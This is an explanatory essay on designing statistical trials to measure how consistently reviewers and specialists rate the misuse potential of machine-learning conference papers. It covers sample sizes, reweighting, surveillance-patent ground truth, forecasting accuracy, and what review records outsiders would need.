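Medical journals provide a good model for comparing groups of reviewers. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) had 119 junior researchers each check one report of a clinical trial, using an online tool that asked about specific information. They compared these answers, and the journals' own reviews of the same manuscripts, with the joint judgement of two experienced reviewers. On average, the junior researchers classified 6.39 of nine items correctly and the usual reviewers 5.03. The junior researchers found 86 per cent of the incompletely reported items, against 20 per cent for the usual reviewers, but also wrongly flagged 39 per cent of the complete ones, against 23 per cent.

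Some of that difference comes from the study's design, because the journals' reviewers wrote free comments without seeing the tool's questions, and the researchers counted any problem they didn't mention as one they had missed. In a misuse trial, every group should answer the same final question. The false alarms are also a concern, because a rubric that increased them this much would do great damage where only one paper in a hundred is hazardous.

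Take the earlier conference of 20,000 papers, where reviewers' flags and a keyword search pick out 1,714 suspected papers and leave 18,286. The organiser draws 450 suspected papers and 300 others at random. They add 60 planted hazardous papers and a safer version of each, for a total of 870. Each one goes to six raters, who work alone and don't see any flags:

- two ordinary reviewers, who rate misuse potential from 1 to 4
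- two ordinary reviewers, who fill in a rubric and then give the same rating
- two specialists, who give only the rating

Ordinary reviewers are assigned to their group at random and rate one trial paper each, so hazardous papers stay rare among those they review. Specialists can rate five each because they normally see suspected papers anyway. The trial therefore needs 3,480 ordinary reviewers and 348 specialists. That number of specialists is a little over half the number of ethics reviewers NeurIPS had in 2025.

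The main outcome is agreement on high ratings. Of the suspected papers that at least one rater in a pair gives a 3 or 4, on what share do both raters do so? To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

papers with at least one high rating. The table assumes that 30 per cent of suspected papers would get one, which is a guess, and 5 per cent of randomly chosen papers, about the share that at least one set of committees flagged in the 2021 experiment.

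| Rise in agreement | Papers with a high rating needed | Suspected papers to draw | Random papers to draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 290 | 970 | 5,800 |
| 20% to 35% | 135 | 450 | 2,700 |
| 20% to 40% | 80 | 270 | 1,600 |

Oversampling suspected papers cuts the work to a sixth. Small trials can miss large differences between groups. The iGEM study by Greene and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

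The results of an oversampled trial don't represent the conference until the organiser reweights them. Each of the 450 suspected papers stands for 1,714 / 450, or about 3.8 papers, and each of the 300 others stands for 18,286 / 300, or about 61. Suppose the reviewers without a rubric give these ratings.

| | Both rate it high | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 suspected papers | 27 | 108 | 315 |
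| 300 other papers | 0 | 6 | 294 |
| Scaled up to 20,000 papers | 103 | 777 | 19,120 |

In the raw data, 19 per cent of papers get at least one high rating, and both raters agree on 19 per cent of those. After reweighting, 4.4 per cent get a high rating, and both raters agree on only 12 per cent of those. Just six high ratings among the unsuspected papers make up almost half of the 777 reweighted split decisions. Because six is a small count, its Poisson interval alone would put the 12 per cent anywhere from 8 to 16. An organiser who mainly wants a figure for the whole conference should sample more unsuspected papers.

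The organiser should decide before the trial what would count as success. A reasonable standard for the rubric is that agreement on suspected papers rises by at least 15 points and by more than chance would explain, while its users catch no fewer of the planted hazards and give no more high ratings to the safer versions. The catch rate matters because the rubric could make reviewers agree more often while missing more hazards. A trial with sixty planted hazards is large enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 70 to 45 per cent, but could easily miss a fall from 70 to 60.

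Requiring authors' consent could bias the results of a misuse trial, because researchers with the most worrying papers might refuse. The 2026 NeurIPS experiment on AI-assisted reviewing covers only papers whose authors agree to it. In 2021 the NeurIPS chairs announced in the call for papers that they would run experiments, and an ethics board decided that they didn't need each author's consent, so they could draw from every submission.

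### What could count as the truth

Planted papers test whether raters recognise dangers that somebody already understands. The accuracy of their ratings of new papers depends on what people later do with the work, which researchers have traced best for surveillance. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined papers from a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020 and the patents that cite them. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which carries the publisher's press release, reports that the study covered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. The number of papers contributing to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people.

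Birhane described the finding as "pervasive and normalised surveillance" in a statement from Trinity College Dublin. The study also found that papers often refer to people as "objects", so a keyword search for "surveillance" would miss many such papers. This is another reason for the trial to include papers that nobody suspected.

A conference could use this kind of record to test its raters. They would judge old computer-vision papers without knowing what came next, and the organiser would check whether the papers they rated higher led to surveillance patents more often. Patents are common enough for a few hundred papers to give a clear answer. But a patent doesn't prove that anyone built the system or harmed anybody with it, and a camera that counts shoppers may be classed as surveillance without being misuse. Some uses also leave no public record. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from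 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the research literature leaves out classified work and companies' unpublished work.

Criminal misuse is even harder to trace to a paper. A fraudster who clones a voice doesn't cite the paper, and the method may have reached them through a company's product or free software. How often attackers draw on published ML research is largely unknown.

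The absence of known misuse is very weak evidence of whether a rating was right. Suppose a panel gives each of 20 papers a 5 per cent chance of serious misuse within two years. If the panel is right and investigators trace every misuse to its paper, there is a 36 per cent chance that they find none. If they trace only one misuse in ten, that chance rises to 90 per cent, and it would be 98 per cent if each paper's true chance of misuse were 1 per cent. Even if all 20 papers led to misuse, investigators who trace one case in ten would have a 12 per cent chance of finding none.

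A rating is even harder to check once the conference acts on it. If the conference has the authors withhold their model and no misuse follows, the rating may have been a false alarm or the restriction may have worked. A known case of misuse doesn't prove a low rating wrong, because among 100 papers that each have a 1 per cent chance of being misused, one will be misused on average.

When specialists can test the danger directly, as with the bank's voice check, the test result can serve as the correct answer. In other cases, the best available reference is probably the judgment of a panel of specialists with plenty of time. But the trial then measures agreement with that panel, and specialists miss some dangers too.

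### What scored forecasts can settle

A large forecasting tournament shows how much an organiser might learn in a few years from scoring raters' probabilities. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) answered 172 questions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. About three years later, 38 of the questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these. The median of many forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by roughly one standard deviation, which is a good reason to combine misuse forecasts.

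Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions would also favour a reviewer who always said 0 per cent. Accuracy on the early questions had no significant correlation with people's estimates of the long-term risks, so a good record on short-term questions can't show whose view of rare disasters to trust.

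Checking predictions of common outcomes takes far fewer papers than checking predictions of rare ones. If raters say that 20 per cent of a group of papers will lead to a public tool within six months, and the true figure is 30 per cent, about 140 papers would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the error. If they say that 1 per cent will lead to fraud, and the true figure is 2 per cent, the same chance of detection takes about 980 papers, even if every fraud is discovered. If only one fraud in ten is discovered, it takes about 9,900. Within a few years, a conference could find out how well its raters predict who will build on a paper, but probably not how well they predict harm.

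### What outsiders would need to see

Outsiders can check some of ICLR's ordinary reviewing because the scores are public. Huang used them to estimate how often a second committee would have disagreed with the first at each ICLR from 2017 to 2025. Conferences publish much less about ethics review. NAACL published its 2021 flags by track, including 9 of 128 industry papers and 4 of 42 demonstrations, which is more detail than most conferences give. But nobody can recheck a total without the underlying records, so the two different counts of papers flagged at NeurIPS in 2022 remain unexplained.

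The 2021 duplicate experiment is only partly open. Both sets of reviews are public for the accepted papers, but reviews of rejected papers stayed private unless the authors chose to release them. Only the program chairs, their workflow manager and the staff of the reviewing platform can use the full data. An outsider would need at least these records for each paper:

- how it entered the sample, and its chance of being drawn
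- every rating and rubric answer from before any discussion, with a code for the rater and their group
- revised ratings, the decision, any conditions and whether the authors met them
- the exact wording of the form
- anything that the conference later learned about how people used the work

Analysts need each paper's chance of selection to reweight an oversampled trial, and codes identifying the raters to separate strictness from real disagreement. If software did some of the screening, Baumann and colleagues also want organisers to publish its prompts, the model version and how it fitted into the review process. For misuse screening, organisers should probably wait until decisions are final, because authors who had the prompt could test their papers against it.

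Rappert lists the lack of information about review outcomes among the reasons why so little life sciences research has been identified as "of concern". But a public list of the papers that reviewers found most dangerous would help people who want to misuse them, and removing the titles may not hide a paper's identity if it is the only one on toxin design. A conference could give the full review records to a few outside researchers under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the counts. It could add titles later for papers whose code has been public for years.
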